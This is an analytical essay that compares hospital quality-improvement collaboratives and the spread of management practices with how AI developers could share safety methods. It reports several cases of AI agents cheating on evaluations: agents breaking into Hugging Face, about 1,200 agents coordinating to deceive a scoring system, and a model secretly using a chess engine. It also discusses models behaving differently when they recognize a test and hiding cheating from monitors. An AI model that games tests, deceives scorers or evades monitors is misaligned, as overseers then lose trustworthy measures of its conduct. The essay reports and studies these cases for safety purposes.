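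An investigator who visited OpenAI in December 2026 would find many safety practices to write down. The most conspicuous might be the monitors that the company built after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but those watch models inside the company and probably play no part in Gray Swan's tests. The breach is also a reason to be cautious about rankings, since OpenAI had the lowest cheating rates in December but one of the year's worst cases of cheating five months earlier. Faisal writes that about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the scoring system.

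The hospital researchers could check their hypotheses against 365 hospitals, but there are only about six leading AI developers. Suppose three of them use a certain practice, and those three have the lowest cheating rates. There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six, so a practice that has no effect has a 1-in-20 chance of being used by exactly the three best performers. If investigators look at 20 such practices, they should expect about one to match the ranking by luck. Scores given to companies' written safety frameworks don't help much, since they measure commitments and not how models behave.

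Testing more models from the same companies adds less evidence than it seems to, because one developer's models are built with many of the same practices. But they can behave very differently. Gray Swan's reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon are dated six days apart, and one model cheated more than twice as often as the other. Anthropic's cheating rate fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. Each company's safety framework covers all its models, so it can't explain these differences.

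Comparing models from the same company may be more useful for finding causes than comparing models from different companies. Anthropic knows what it changed between the two versions of Opus, and much else about how the company works presumably stayed the same. An outsider comparing Opus with Gemini has to consider everything that differs between the two companies.

Unlike hospitals, developers can also run the same case twice with one thing changed. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The measured rate of cheating fell from 33.0% with ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant failure. Because only the instructions changed, they very likely caused the fall. Four models cheated more under stricter instructions,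 so a practice that helped on average would have been wrong for some models.

A developer could test a training practice in the same way. It would finish training one copy of a partly trained model with the practice and another without it, then give both to an outside tester. This would take a lot of computing power, but it would not require the large sample that the industry will never have. A ranking would then be needed only to choose which practices to test.

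Someone would still have to find out what the top developer does, and AI developers resemble the secretive organizations that Bradley and colleagues had in mind. The secrecy may be starting to ease. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations, and raises the question of how to make the results useful. Evaluators who work inside several companies could make the equivalent of the hospital visits if their contracts let them describe one company's methods to another. Improvement collaboratives, in which organizations share their own practices, are another way around the secrecy.

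### When models recognize a test

AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do. This problem doesn't arise when measuring how quickly hospitals treat heart attacks.

Suppose a model cheats in a fraction *c* of real tasks, recognizes a fraction *r* of tests, and never cheats when it recognizes one. Its measured cheating rate will be *c*(1 − *r*). A model that cheats in 10% of real tasks and never recognizes a test will score 10%. A model that cheats in 20% of real tasks but recognizes 80% of tests will score 4%, so it will look better even though it cheats twice as often. If recognition improves with ability, scores will understate cheating most for the most capable models, and other developers may copy the wrong company.

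Recognizing a test can also raise a model's score. The model may look for the answers or the scoring program, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and cheat in ways that ordinary work would never prompt. Scores can therefore be too high or too low, and nobody can correct them without knowing how each model reacts when it recognizes a test.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private, but a model may still notice that a task looks artificial.

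A model's rank can also depend on how the test is worded. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked Astra to play chess against a strong program in a test of "your ability". Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games. When Hoang specified that "ability" meant the model's own thinking, Astra used the engine in none of five games, and lost. Astra may have misunderstood the original rule, or the definition may have made the test more obvious. Five games are too few to tell which, but a benchmark with the original wording would have ranked Astra last, and adding the definition would have moved it to first.

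Testers also miss some of the cheating. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, looked for it with an AI monitor and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST, the American standards agency, says its figures show what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. According to Kouremetis, NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs it examined from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. His own study found it in 37.1% of successful runs. The two figures measure different things and cover different models, but much of the gap probably comes from how hard each team looked.

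The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that more capable models could find ways to cheat that are harder to detect. A falling rate of detected cheating might then mean that models were cheating less or that they were hiding it better.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds loopholes into coding tasks so that a program, rather than a human or AI judge, can tell whenever a model uses one. This should make counts of how often models use known loopholes much more reliable. The method can't count cheating that the designers didn't foresee, and a capable model may learn to recognize a planted loophole.

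A check against real use would help most. An outside team could draw a random sample of real tasks from each developer, remove users' personal details, and run the same monitor on all of them. If the developers ranked in roughly the same order as in Gray Swan's tests, investigators would have good reason to start with the top-ranked developers. Only the developers have the records needed, and each would have to let its competitors see how it compared.

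## Whether organized sharing between organizations improves results

Hospitals compete for patients and staff, but by 2003 about a thousand health care organizations had joined improvement collaboratives, where they showed other members how they were doing on a shared problem. AI developers could do the same. Each would keep its own methods but learn within weeks what had worked or failed elsewhere.

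Most published reports on collaboratives are favorable. Evaluations that also tracked organizations outside the program are less favorable, because those organizations often improved just as fast.

### How a collaborative runs

The best-known version is the Breakthrough Series, which the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American nonprofit, designed in the mid-1990s. According to the institute's paper *The Breakthrough Series* (2003), the organizers choose a topic and recruit 5 to 15 experts, including clinicians who have already achieved unusually good results. The experts set the aim, choose the measures and list changes that research supports.

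Between 12 and 160 teams then sign up for 6 to 15 months. Each sends about three people to three learning sessions. Experts do most of the teaching at the first session, and by the second and third the teams mainly teach one another. Between sessions, each team tests changes on a small scale in its own organization. A team that wants surgeries to start on time might try a new checklist with one surgeon for one day, measure the delay, fix what went wrong and try again with five surgeons. Every month, each team sends the whole group a one-page report with its aim, charts, the changes it tried and the results.

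The first collaborative aimed to cut cesarean section rates by at least 30% within a year. By their own figures, about 15% of the organizations cut their rates by 25% or more, and another half cut them by 10% to 25%. So most improved but missed the target.

The institute chose topics where good evidence already existed but most hospitals weren't acting on it, and where a few had shown that much better results were possible. It was trying to close "a gap between what we know and what we do." This kind of collaborative spreads known answers, so experts need to have those answers before it starts.

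### The Michigan project

The most famous collaborative aimed to reduce infections from central venous catheters, tubes that doctors place in a large vein to give drugs or monitor a patient. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reports on 103 intensive-care units, nearly all in Michigan. The units adopted five practices that American health officials already recommended: washing hands, using full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding veins in the groin, and removing catheters that patients no longer needed.

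Most of the effort went into getting people to follow all five practices every time. Each unit chose a doctor and a nurse as leaders, and they joined a conference call every two weeks and a statewide meeting twice a year. Units put the supplies on one cart and used a checklist, and staff stopped colleagues who skipped a step, except in emergencies. Infection-control specialists counted the infections each month, and the units received the figures.

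The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. (A catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day.) The median rate among units fell from 2.7 to zero within three months and stayed at zero.

A median of zero can result from small numbers even if the typical unit has not eliminated these infections. The median unit had about 511 catheter-days in its baseline period. At 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, a unit of that size would average 0.7 infections a quarter, and the chance of having none is e^(−0.7), or about half. About half the units could therefore report zero in any given quarter while infections continued at that rate.

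The "before" and "after" averages also partly describe different units, because 48 of the 103 units supplied no baseline data. This probably doesn't explain the improvement, since the 53 units with continuous data showed a larger fall than the full group.

A bigger problem is that the project had no comparison group. Every team wanted to take part and choose its own starting date, so the researchers couldn't randomize participation or timing. They also didn't measure what each component contributed. Some of the benefit may have come from switching to chlorhexidine, a better antiseptic, which a hospital can do without joining a project. At the start, 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. The organizers wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 43 hospitals had it on their catheter carts.

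### Matching Michigan

England's health service tried to repeat Michigan's success with a program called Matching Michigan, which ran in more than 200 intensive-care units from April 2009 to March 2011. In adult units, the reported rate fell from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.48, almost the same as Michigan's final rate. The program looks very successful if only the first and last figures are compared.

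But the English units joined in four successive groups, so the later groups showed what happened without the program. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) point out in *Explaining Matching Michigan* that units still waiting to join were reducing infections as fast as units already taking part. Each new group started at about the infection rate the previous group had reached. Infections that patients had caught before arriving in intensive care fell at the same pace, although the program did nothing about those. Units that attended both training days did not have lower infection rates than the rest.

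This is a secular trend, and several policies in England could have caused it. The government had issued instructions on catheters in 2007, hospitals had to report certain dangerous infections, and inspectors had new powers to enforce hygiene.

The program may have helped in ways this comparison can't detect. Its materials were on a public website from the start, and units that knew they would join later may have begun early. If so, the waiting units weren't a valid comparison group, and the program caused some of the trend.

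The infection counts were also unreliable. English units chose how to collect their own data, while Michigan's organizers had asked for counts from infection-control staff independent of the units. A check of 17 English units found that the highest rate of blood sampling per patient-day was about eight times the lowest. A unit that tests less will find fewer infections, even if its hygiene is no better. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* describes the permanent national system that followed, with standard definitions for counting these infections. That system may have been the program's most durable result.

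Dixon-Woods and her colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of them in the program. One of the 17 transformed its practices in response, five stepped up work they had already begun, and 11 changed little. The five practices were new to many staff in Michigan, but in England they had been official policy for two years. A government agency ran the English program, and some doctors suspected it would use their data to shame them. The English teams never met again after two training days, and few people joined the online sessions. Michigan's teams had kept meeting, often overnight, and had gradually taken over running the meetings.

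The English results cast doubt on the size of Michigan's effect more than on its existence. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a later comparison in which deaths in hospital fell more at 95 Michigan hospitals than at 364 others nearby, though deaths within 30 days did not fall more. They also cite a randomized trial in a different setting, where hospitals using the Michigan program improved faster than the trend. The program probably works where the practices are new and the staff want it, but nobody knows how much of the fall from 7.7 to 1.4 would have happened without it.

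### Comparing with hospitals outside the program

Evaluators can allow for a secular trend by measuring other organizations over the same period. They subtract the outsiders' change from the participants' change:

effect = (after − before) for participants − (after − before) for outsiders

The Safer Patients Initiative, another British program, shows how much this matters. Its first phase worked with four hospitals for 18 months, and *Large scale organisational intervention to improve patient safety in four UK hospitals* (Benning, Ghaleb and colleagues, 2011) compared them with 18 others. *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals* compared nine hospitals in the second phase with nine matched hospitals outside the program. The last column of the table is a simple subtraction, without the evaluators' adjustments for differences between patients.

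| **Measure** | **Hospitals in the program** | **Hospitals outside it** | **Difference in change** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Breathing rate recorded 6–12 hours after admission, phase 1** | 37% to 78% | 40% to 69% | 12 points better |
| **Pneumonia severity scored, phase 1** | 2% to 9% | 2% to 23% | 14 points worse |
| **Pneumonia severity scored, phase 2** | 2.0% to 41.7% | 1.9% to 21.4% | 20 points better |
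| **Deaths among high-risk medical patients, phase 2** | 10.3% to 6.1% | 17.3% to 21.4% | 8 points better |

The recording of breathing rates rose 41 points in the program's hospitals, but it also rose 29 points in hospitals outside the program. Without that comparison, the program would have got credit for the full rise. This was one of the few measures on which the program had a statistically significant effect. In phase 2, use of soap and hand rub rose sharply and two hospital infections became much rarer, but both changes were about the same inside and outside the program. The Health Foundation's *Safer Patients Initiative* (2011), a summary by the charity that funded the program, acknowledges that the evaluators found no significant added effect in phase 2.

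The death rates look like an exception, since the difference in phase 2 was statistically significant, but better care couldn't have produced a gap that large. The gap comes from about five fewer deaths than expected among 114 patients in the program and about five more than expected among 112 outside it, and reviewers classed fewer than 8% of the deaths as avoidable.

Small samples can also make a real benefit hard to detect. In phase 2, the scoring of pneumonia rose by 20 points more in the participating hospitals, but each group had only about 50 or 60 patients at each stage, and the margin of error ran from a sizable harm to an elevenfold improvement in the odds. On most measures, the evaluation is stronger evidence against large effects than against modest ones.

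### What the reviews found

Schouten, Hulscher and colleagues (2008), in *Evidence for the impact of quality improvement collaboratives*, found 72 reports on collaboratives published between 1995 and mid-2006. Sixty had no comparison group, and 53 of those reported improvements, some as large as 80%. Only nine studies had a stronger design, and seven of them found some effect, though the effects were less impressive than that count suggests.

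One of the nine was a randomized trial in newborn intensive care. In the participating hospitals, 55% of the infants in the study received an important lung treatment in the delivery room, compared with 18% in the other hospitals. The trial counts as one of the seven successes, although it found no significant reduction in deaths or collapsed lungs and no improvement in 20 of 23 secondary measures of care. The only other randomized trial, on children with asthma, found no effect on any of the main measures.

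A later review of research up to 2014 identified 220 studies of collaboratives, of which only 64 met basic design standards. According to NIHR, Britain's public funder of health research, 83% of the 64 studies found an improvement in at least one main measure, and 73% found one in at least half of their main measures. The success rate differs by type of study.

| **Design** | **Studies** | **Improved at least one main measure** |
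|---|---|---|
| **Randomized trial** | 10 | 60% |
| **Before and after, with comparison sites** | 24 | 83% |
| **One series of measurements over time, mostly without comparison sites** | 30 | 90% |

The studies whose designs do least to rule out improvement that would have happened anyway report the most success. We would expect this pattern if such improvement were inflating the results, but the randomized trials were also shorter, with a median of 20 months against 42 for the series, and may have ended before some benefits appeared.

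If a study counts as a success when any one measure improves, a useless program can easily appear to work by chance. By the usual statistical test, such a program has about a 2.5% chance of seeming to improve any single measure. With ten independent measures, the chance that at least one seems to improve is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. An evaluator can avoid this by naming one main outcome before the program starts.

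Publication bias adds to the problem, because researchers are more likely to write up a success and journals are more likely to print it. Suppose 40 out of 100 collaboratives help. If 90% of the successes are published but only 30% of the failures are, readers will see 36 successes and 18 failures and conclude that two-thirds of collaboratives work.

More recent reviews haven't resolved the matter. *The effectiveness of the quality improvement collaborative strategy* (Garcia-Elorrio, Rowe and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 29 studies from 12 low- and middle-income countries. Collaboratives alone tended to improve patients' health by less than two percentage points. Collaboratives that also trained staff seemed to do far better, in some cases more than doubling a measure of health, but the evidence for this comes from a few weak studies. Perhaps the training caused most of the improvement, or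 perhaps staff who lack basic skills can't use what other teams tell them.

In *How and under what circumstances do quality improvement collaboratives lead to better outcomes?*, Zamboni, Baker and colleagues (2020) link success to good outside support, well-functioning teams, committed leaders and a topic that fits national priorities, but call the evidence for these links weak. They also mention a large British trial of a collaborative on abdominal surgery, which found no survival benefit. Bapat and Pearlman's 2024 survey of collaboratives in newborn care, *The role of QI collaboratives in neonatology*, is more favorable, but it discusses selected studies and so can't correct for publication bias.

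Collaboratives on catheter infections have the best record. The research behind the recommended practices is strong, the steps are simple, and intensive-care staff are used to following protocols. Collaboratives on vaguer problems have done worse. The Health Foundation's *Collaboratives* (2009) recommends comparing participants with sites that didn't take part, but most evaluators still don't make that comparison.

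### Which part does the work

A collaborative combines meetings, calls, expert help and shared data, and an ordinary evaluation can't separate their effects. But NIATx 200, a trial in American addiction clinics, compared three services with one another and with a combination of all three, according to its protocol, *Disseminating quality improvement*. The services were monthly group conference calls, coaching for each clinic, and a series of learning sessions where clinics met face to face.

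*Influence of participation in a quality improvement collaborative on staff perceptions* describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 201 clinics in five states to four groups: 49 received only calls, 50 only coaching, 54 only learning sessions, and 48 all three. The 18-month program aimed to shorten waits, admit more patients and keep them in treatment.

Coaching cut the average wait by 4.6 days, learning sessions cut it by 3.5, and the full package cut it by 4.7. The calls had no significant effect on any outcome. The number of new patients rose by 19.5% in the coached clinics and 8.9% in those with the full package. No group got significantly better at keeping patients in treatment. Coaching cost about $2,900 per clinic and the full package about $7,900, not counting the clinics' own time.

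In the trial, regular calls where clinics compared notes, the part of a collaborative that most resembles sharing, had no measurable effect on their own. Coaching from an expert who worked with one clinic at a time did about as well as the whole program. A coach who visits many clinics also carries ideas between them, so coaching may be a form of sharing too, with the coach responsible for adapting each idea to the clinic. The trial had no group without any help, so a general trend over time could account for part of the shorter waits, but it can't explain why coached clinics did better than those with only calls.

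### What collaboratives standardize

In the Breakthrough Series, every team adopts the same aim, measures and reporting dates. Experts recommend changes, but each team chooses which ones to try and adapts them. This resembles the middle position on AI rules, in which developers use the same measures but choose their own methods.

The Michigan project was stricter, since all the units were to follow the same five practices, though they could choose when to start and how to organize the work. Its success is therefore partly evidence for using common methods when good research already supports them. A collaborative can move a field from varied practices toward a standard, and the teams' reports show where the standard doesn't fit.

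Michigan has since built many collaboratives, mostly in surgery, with money from the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan. Hospitals in some of them have improved faster than comparable hospitals in a national program. McGowan, Martin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 38 people involved in the collaboratives for *What are the features of high-performing quality improvement collaboratives?* The collaboratives identify surgeons with unusually good results and spread their practices, an approach called positive deviance. A central office checks the data and adjusts for how sick each hospital's patients are, so surgeons can't easily dismiss bad figures.

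The hospitals are competitors, so the collaboratives bar members from using the shared data for commercial advantage or claiming publicly to be better than another member. The insurer pays for the program but doesn't get the surgeons' data. Inside the group, rivalry helps, because surgeons dislike coming last among their peers.

McGowan and colleagues chose this program because it had done well, and they didn't study any that had failed. Collaboratives with disappointing results may have similar rules and equally diligent offices. But the interviews show that competitors can share unflattering figures for years if they trust the terms.

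### What AI developers already share

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI developers have to a standing collaborative. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members, which did not include xAI, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

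An exchange like this can be useful without charts or learning sessions. If one company finds a trick that gets past its weapons filter, the others can test the trick on their own filters the same day. But the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often a warning has led another company to fix something. The agreement also set no numerical target or common measure of progress. As a way to change companies' routine work, the exchange looks more like the conference calls in the addiction trial than like coaching.

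In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results that August. The companies switched off some safeguards outside the models so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were at least as well aligned overall as its own. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated too readily with simulated misuse. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, so they made fewer false statements but were less useful.

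Each company learned something its own staff might have missed or played down, and it is hard to dismiss a rival's tests as too lenient. The exercise still lacked many features of a collaborative. The two companies used different tests, so readers couldn't combine the results into one comparison, and each knew its own models far better than the other's. Neither committed to a target or a date for testing again. OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it released between the tests and the publication, had improved on sycophancy and misuse. The exercise is very unlikely to have caused those improvements, because the model was nearly finished when the tests took place. If the companies had compared results a year apart, they might have credited the exercise with progress that was already under way.

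Anthropic and OpenAI were still rivals at the time. At the start of August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to its models, alleging a breach of its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

Joint research has continued. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with academic colleagues, attacked 12 existing defenses against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although many had near-perfect results when first reported. A collaborative's shared measure provides one demanding test for everyone, and the standards authority that the three companies are planning could supply such measures regularly.

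### Designing a collaborative for six developers

Some AI safety problems meet the Breakthrough Series' conditions for a topic better than others. Monitoring AI agents inside a company is a good candidate because OpenAI has shown that it is feasible, and the other developers could report how quickly their own monitors catch planted misbehavior. Deciding when a model's biology capabilities are too dangerous fits the conditions less well, because the experts couldn't yet write the list of proven changes.

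Hospitals also have some advantages that developers lack. Michigan's project had 103 units, while there are only about six leading developers. Before the project started, its units were reporting nearly 700 infections a year, so a team could see within months whether a change was helping. Developers could get similar feedback on cheating or on failed filters, but not on catastrophes. Hospitals also lose little to competitors by sharing how they prevent infections, whereas a developer that learns how a rival trains honest agents may also learn how to build a better product.

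The Michigan surgeons' rules would help with rivalry, but hiding names wouldn't, because with six members anyone could guess which figures belonged to whom. An outside organization would have to hold the raw data and pass on only what the members had agreed to share.

If results were already improving for other reasons, it would be hard to tell whether such a program helped. The rate at which Anthropic's models cheated in Gray Swan's tests fell by 71% between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If a collaborative on cheating had begun between those two models, evaluators could have credited it with a drop that would have happened anyway.

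A Canadian trial in newborn intensive care used a design that could avoid this problem. One group of hospitals worked on lung disease and the other on infections, so every hospital got some help and each group served as the comparison for the other. Three randomly chosen developers could spend six months reducing cheating by their models while the other three worked on making theirs resist hidden instructions, with the same outside testers measuring all six on both. If the first three improved more on cheating and the others improved more on hidden instructions, a general trend would be unlikely to explain the difference.

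With only six developers, even the clearest possible result would have a 1-in-20 chance of arising by luck. Ideas could also spread between the groups, as they did in England, and make the program look less effective than it was. Repeating the experiment with new topics would help more than running it longer, because each new random division of the developers is another test.

### Antitrust limits

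American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices or on limits to what they produce. Courts judge most other cooperation case by case, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Developers therefore take much less legal risk by sharing a filter's failure rate than by agreeing that nobody will release a model until its filter meets a target, although the agreement would probably do more for safety.

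Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks on safety, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

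The suit is about slowing development, not exchanging test results, but it may still make company lawyers nervous about any meeting between rivals. When the US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission gave similar guidance in 2014, when they told companies that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

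A 1969 case gives some support to the experts' caution about an exemption. The Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint program on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies had agreed to share their patents, and the government argued that this removed any reward for getting ahead. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. AI developers could misuse a safety collaborative in the same way, by agreeing not to adopt an expensive safeguard before the slowest member does.

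Publishing each developer's results would make that harder to hide, but it would also take away the privacy that persuaded Michigan's surgeons to share bad figures. A collaborative could publish its measures and each company's results after a delay, such as six months, but keep attacks secret for as long as they worked. Members would also need to avoid discussing prices, release dates and computing plans, and each would have to remain free to adopt a safeguard before the others did.

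## Whether good practices spread without a requirement

When one developer adopts a better safeguard, only its own models become safer unless its rivals copy it. People who would let methods differ for now expect rivals to copy a good method once it appears. Research on other industries gives this expectation limited support. Organizations often ignore profitable methods for years, and they sometimes adopt the visible part of a practice without the part that works.

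### What speeds adoption

The best-known account of how new practices spread is Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). Rogers argued that people adopt a practice faster if it is clearly better than what they do now, fits their habits and values, and is easy to understand, and if they can try it on a small scale and see how it worked for others. Hybrid corn had most of these advantages, since a farmer could plant a few rows and the neighbors could see the harvest. Even so, it took from 1928 to 1941 for all but two of the 259 Iowa farmers in an early study to adopt it.

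Rogers thought preventive practices spread especially slowly because their benefits are hard to see. A weapons filter has this problem, since customers complain about the harmless questions it blocks but nobody sees any attack it prevents.

Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues reviewed nearly 500 sources on how practices spread in 2004, most of them about health services. They concluded that a practice's features don't determine whether it spreads, because a change that is simple for one hospital may be hard for another. They also found that orders from above increase an organization's motivation to adopt a practice but not its ability to do so. Managers who fear such orders can spend their time guessing what officials will require next. AI developers may therefore need help adopting safety practices, whether or not those practices are required.

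In 1996 Gabriel Szulanski published a study of 122 attempts to transfer successful practices between units of the same company, at eight companies. His questionnaires suggested that a lack of understanding hindered transfers more than unwillingness did, though managers tend to blame unwillingness, such as a division rejecting anything it didn't invent. The recipients often didn't know enough to use the practice, or nobody was sure why it worked. Poor relations between the two units also got in the way. These problems arose even though the units had no trade secrets to protect from each other. If OpenAI doesn't know why GPT-6.2 Astra cheats so rarely, it can't tell its rivals what to copy, even if it is happy to help.

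### The Indian textile experiment

*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the few randomized experiments on whether companies adopt better methods and keep them. The experiment started in 2008 at 17 textile firms near Mumbai, with 28 plants between them. Consultants spent a month at plants in every firm, diagnosing problems and recommending changes from a list of 38 practices standard in American, European and Japanese factories. At randomly chosen firms, they stayed four more months to help put the changes in place.

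The extra help raised output by 9.4% and productivity by 16.6%. The researchers estimated that it added $325,000 a year to each plant's profits, roughly doubling them. The table shows the share of the 38 practices that the plants used.

| | **Before** | **End of the first study (2011)** | **2017** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plants with five months of help** | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| **Plants with one month of diagnosis** | 28% | 40% | 32% |

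More than 100 other plants around Mumbai, which got no advice, didn't change their practices on average between 2008 and 2011.

*Management practices and productivity in India* (Bloom and Patnaik, 2018) attributes the neglect of these practices mainly to a lack of information. Some owners had never heard of daily factory meetings or standard operating procedures. Others knew about quality control but thought they didn't need it, because their cloth was as good as other local firms'. Weak competition also let badly run firms survive, since tariffs kept out imports and new firms struggled to raise money. These explanations are less certain than the effect on productivity, because the researchers could test that effect by randomizing the consulting but had to rely largely on what owners said and consultants saw to explain the neglect.

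Executives who saw the changes work soon copied them to their firms' other plants, where use of the practices rose by 17.5 percentage points without any consulting. But when the researchers returned in 2017, few practices had spread between firms.

They also found that plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, though the plants that received help were still well ahead. Plants were more likely to drop a practice if the plant manager had changed, if the directors were busy, or if few other firms used it. The last finding is a reason to doubt that one AI developer will keep up an unusual safeguard until the others see its value.

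AI researchers know much more about their rivals than the mill owners did, because they read one another's papers and often change employers. But the textile practices hardly spread between firms even though they doubled profits, and a safeguard that mostly protects strangers may earn its developer nothing. Stronger competition might have driven the badly managed mills out of business, but it won't drive out a careless AI developer unless customers or courts punish carelessness.

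Slow adoption also occurs outside poor countries and family firms. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* cites a 1961 study by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that half of the major American iron and steel firms took more than ten years to adopt two important technologies that all of them eventually used.

The same paper describes an experiment with soccer-ball makers in Pakistan. The researchers invented a cutting method that wasted less material and gave it to some of the firms, but after 15 months few were using it. The firms paid their cutters by the piece, and the new method slowed them down at first, so some cutters told the owners it was no good. When the researchers offered one cutter and one printer per firm about a month's pay for showing the owner that they could use the method, more firms adopted it. At an AI developer, engineers whose success depends on launching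 a product on time might likewise play down the merits of a rival's filter.

### Copying for legitimacy

Organizations also adopt practices for reasons that have little to do with results. In a 1983 paper, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organizations in the same field become alike. Governments and powerful partners push them to conform, professionals who trained together bring the same ideas to each employer, and managers who don't know what works imitate organizations that seem successful or legitimate. DiMaggio and Powell argued that a practice can spread in each of these ways without any evidence that it makes an organization more efficient.

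AI safety has plenty of this kind of uncertainty, so a practice's being common among developers is poor evidence that it works. A standard-setter who picks the most common practice could end up requiring one that is merely fashionable.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Alex Haynes and colleagues tested it at eight hospitals in eight countries and published striking results in 2009. Hospitals around the world adopted it. From 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues compared surgical outcomes at 101 of these hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each introduced one.

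| | **Eight hospitals (2009)** | **Ontario (2014)** |
|---|---|---|
| **Operations before and after** | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| **Deaths** | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| **Complications** | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| **Statistically significant** | Both | Neither |

The Ontario study was large enough to rule out a benefit as big as the original one, but not a modest benefit. Its margin of error for the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, while deaths in the eight hospitals had fallen by almost half.

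Lucian Leape, a pioneer of patient safety, thought the most likely explanation was that many Ontario teams hadn't really used the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in well over 90% of operations, but someone can tick all 19 boxes without the team talking through them. The eight hospitals in the original study had volunteered, and each had a local team to introduce the checklist and train the staff. Even in those hospitals, the share of patients who received all six safety steps that researchers tracked rose only from 34% to 57%.

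Ontario also had less room to improve. In the original study, deaths at the four hospitals in richer countries fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that could have been due to chance, and most of the benefit came from the other four hospitals.

Or the original study may have overstated the effect. It had no comparison group, so outcomes may have been improving anyway, and the staff knew that researchers were watching them. A later Norwegian trial partly addressed this by randomizing the order in which surgical departments at two hospitals started using the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, though the overall fall in deaths wasn't statistically significant. This makes it more likely that the checklist works when teams use it properly, and that Ontario's hospitals adopted it without making a habit of using it properly.

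Ontario's experience complicates the case for both sides of the AI debate. Official pressure spread the surgical checklist to nearly every hospital very quickly, which voluntary copying might not have done. But officials measured whether hospitals said they had used the checklist, and although reported use was high, there was little sign that surgery became safer.

### Safety frameworks since 2023

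Safety frameworks spread quickly among leading AI developers, though no law required them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind released its own in May 2024, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

The sixteen companies that made the Seoul promise that month had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to keep it. Four more companies joined later. In March 2025, METR (2025) listed twelve frameworks, and its December list covered the same twelve companies. So three leaders acted within eight months, and nine more companies had frameworks soon after the public deadline. The spread then stopped, with eight of the twenty signatories missing from the list. Some of the nine might have published anyway, but the timing suggests that the deadline influenced them more than the leaders'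 example did.

The frameworks also vary in what they cover. METR points out that Cohere's focuses more on risks from particular uses, such as insecure code and illegal discrimination, than on catastrophes. DiMaggio and Powell would expect some companies to adopt the form of a framework because respectable developers have one. Cohere may also sincerely believe that its models are too weak to help with a biological weapon.

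A company that has a safety framework may not let it hold up a release. xAI set a limit on how often its models could lie in a test called MASK. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, well over the limit. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the basic safety document it had promised governments. Google said it had tested the model before release.

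The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) concluded that developers were publishing and updating their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks "have weak teeth". The institute advocates stricter rules, but its judgment fits what happened at xAI. The timing is another sign that deadlines prompt companies to write documents, as the Seoul promise did.

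### Filters for biological weapons

Filters seem to have spread faster than frameworks. Anthropic turned on its stricter weapons safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI followed in July, when it launched an agent that it treated as High risk for biology. In August xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) described safeguards to refuse requests that would make it easier to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

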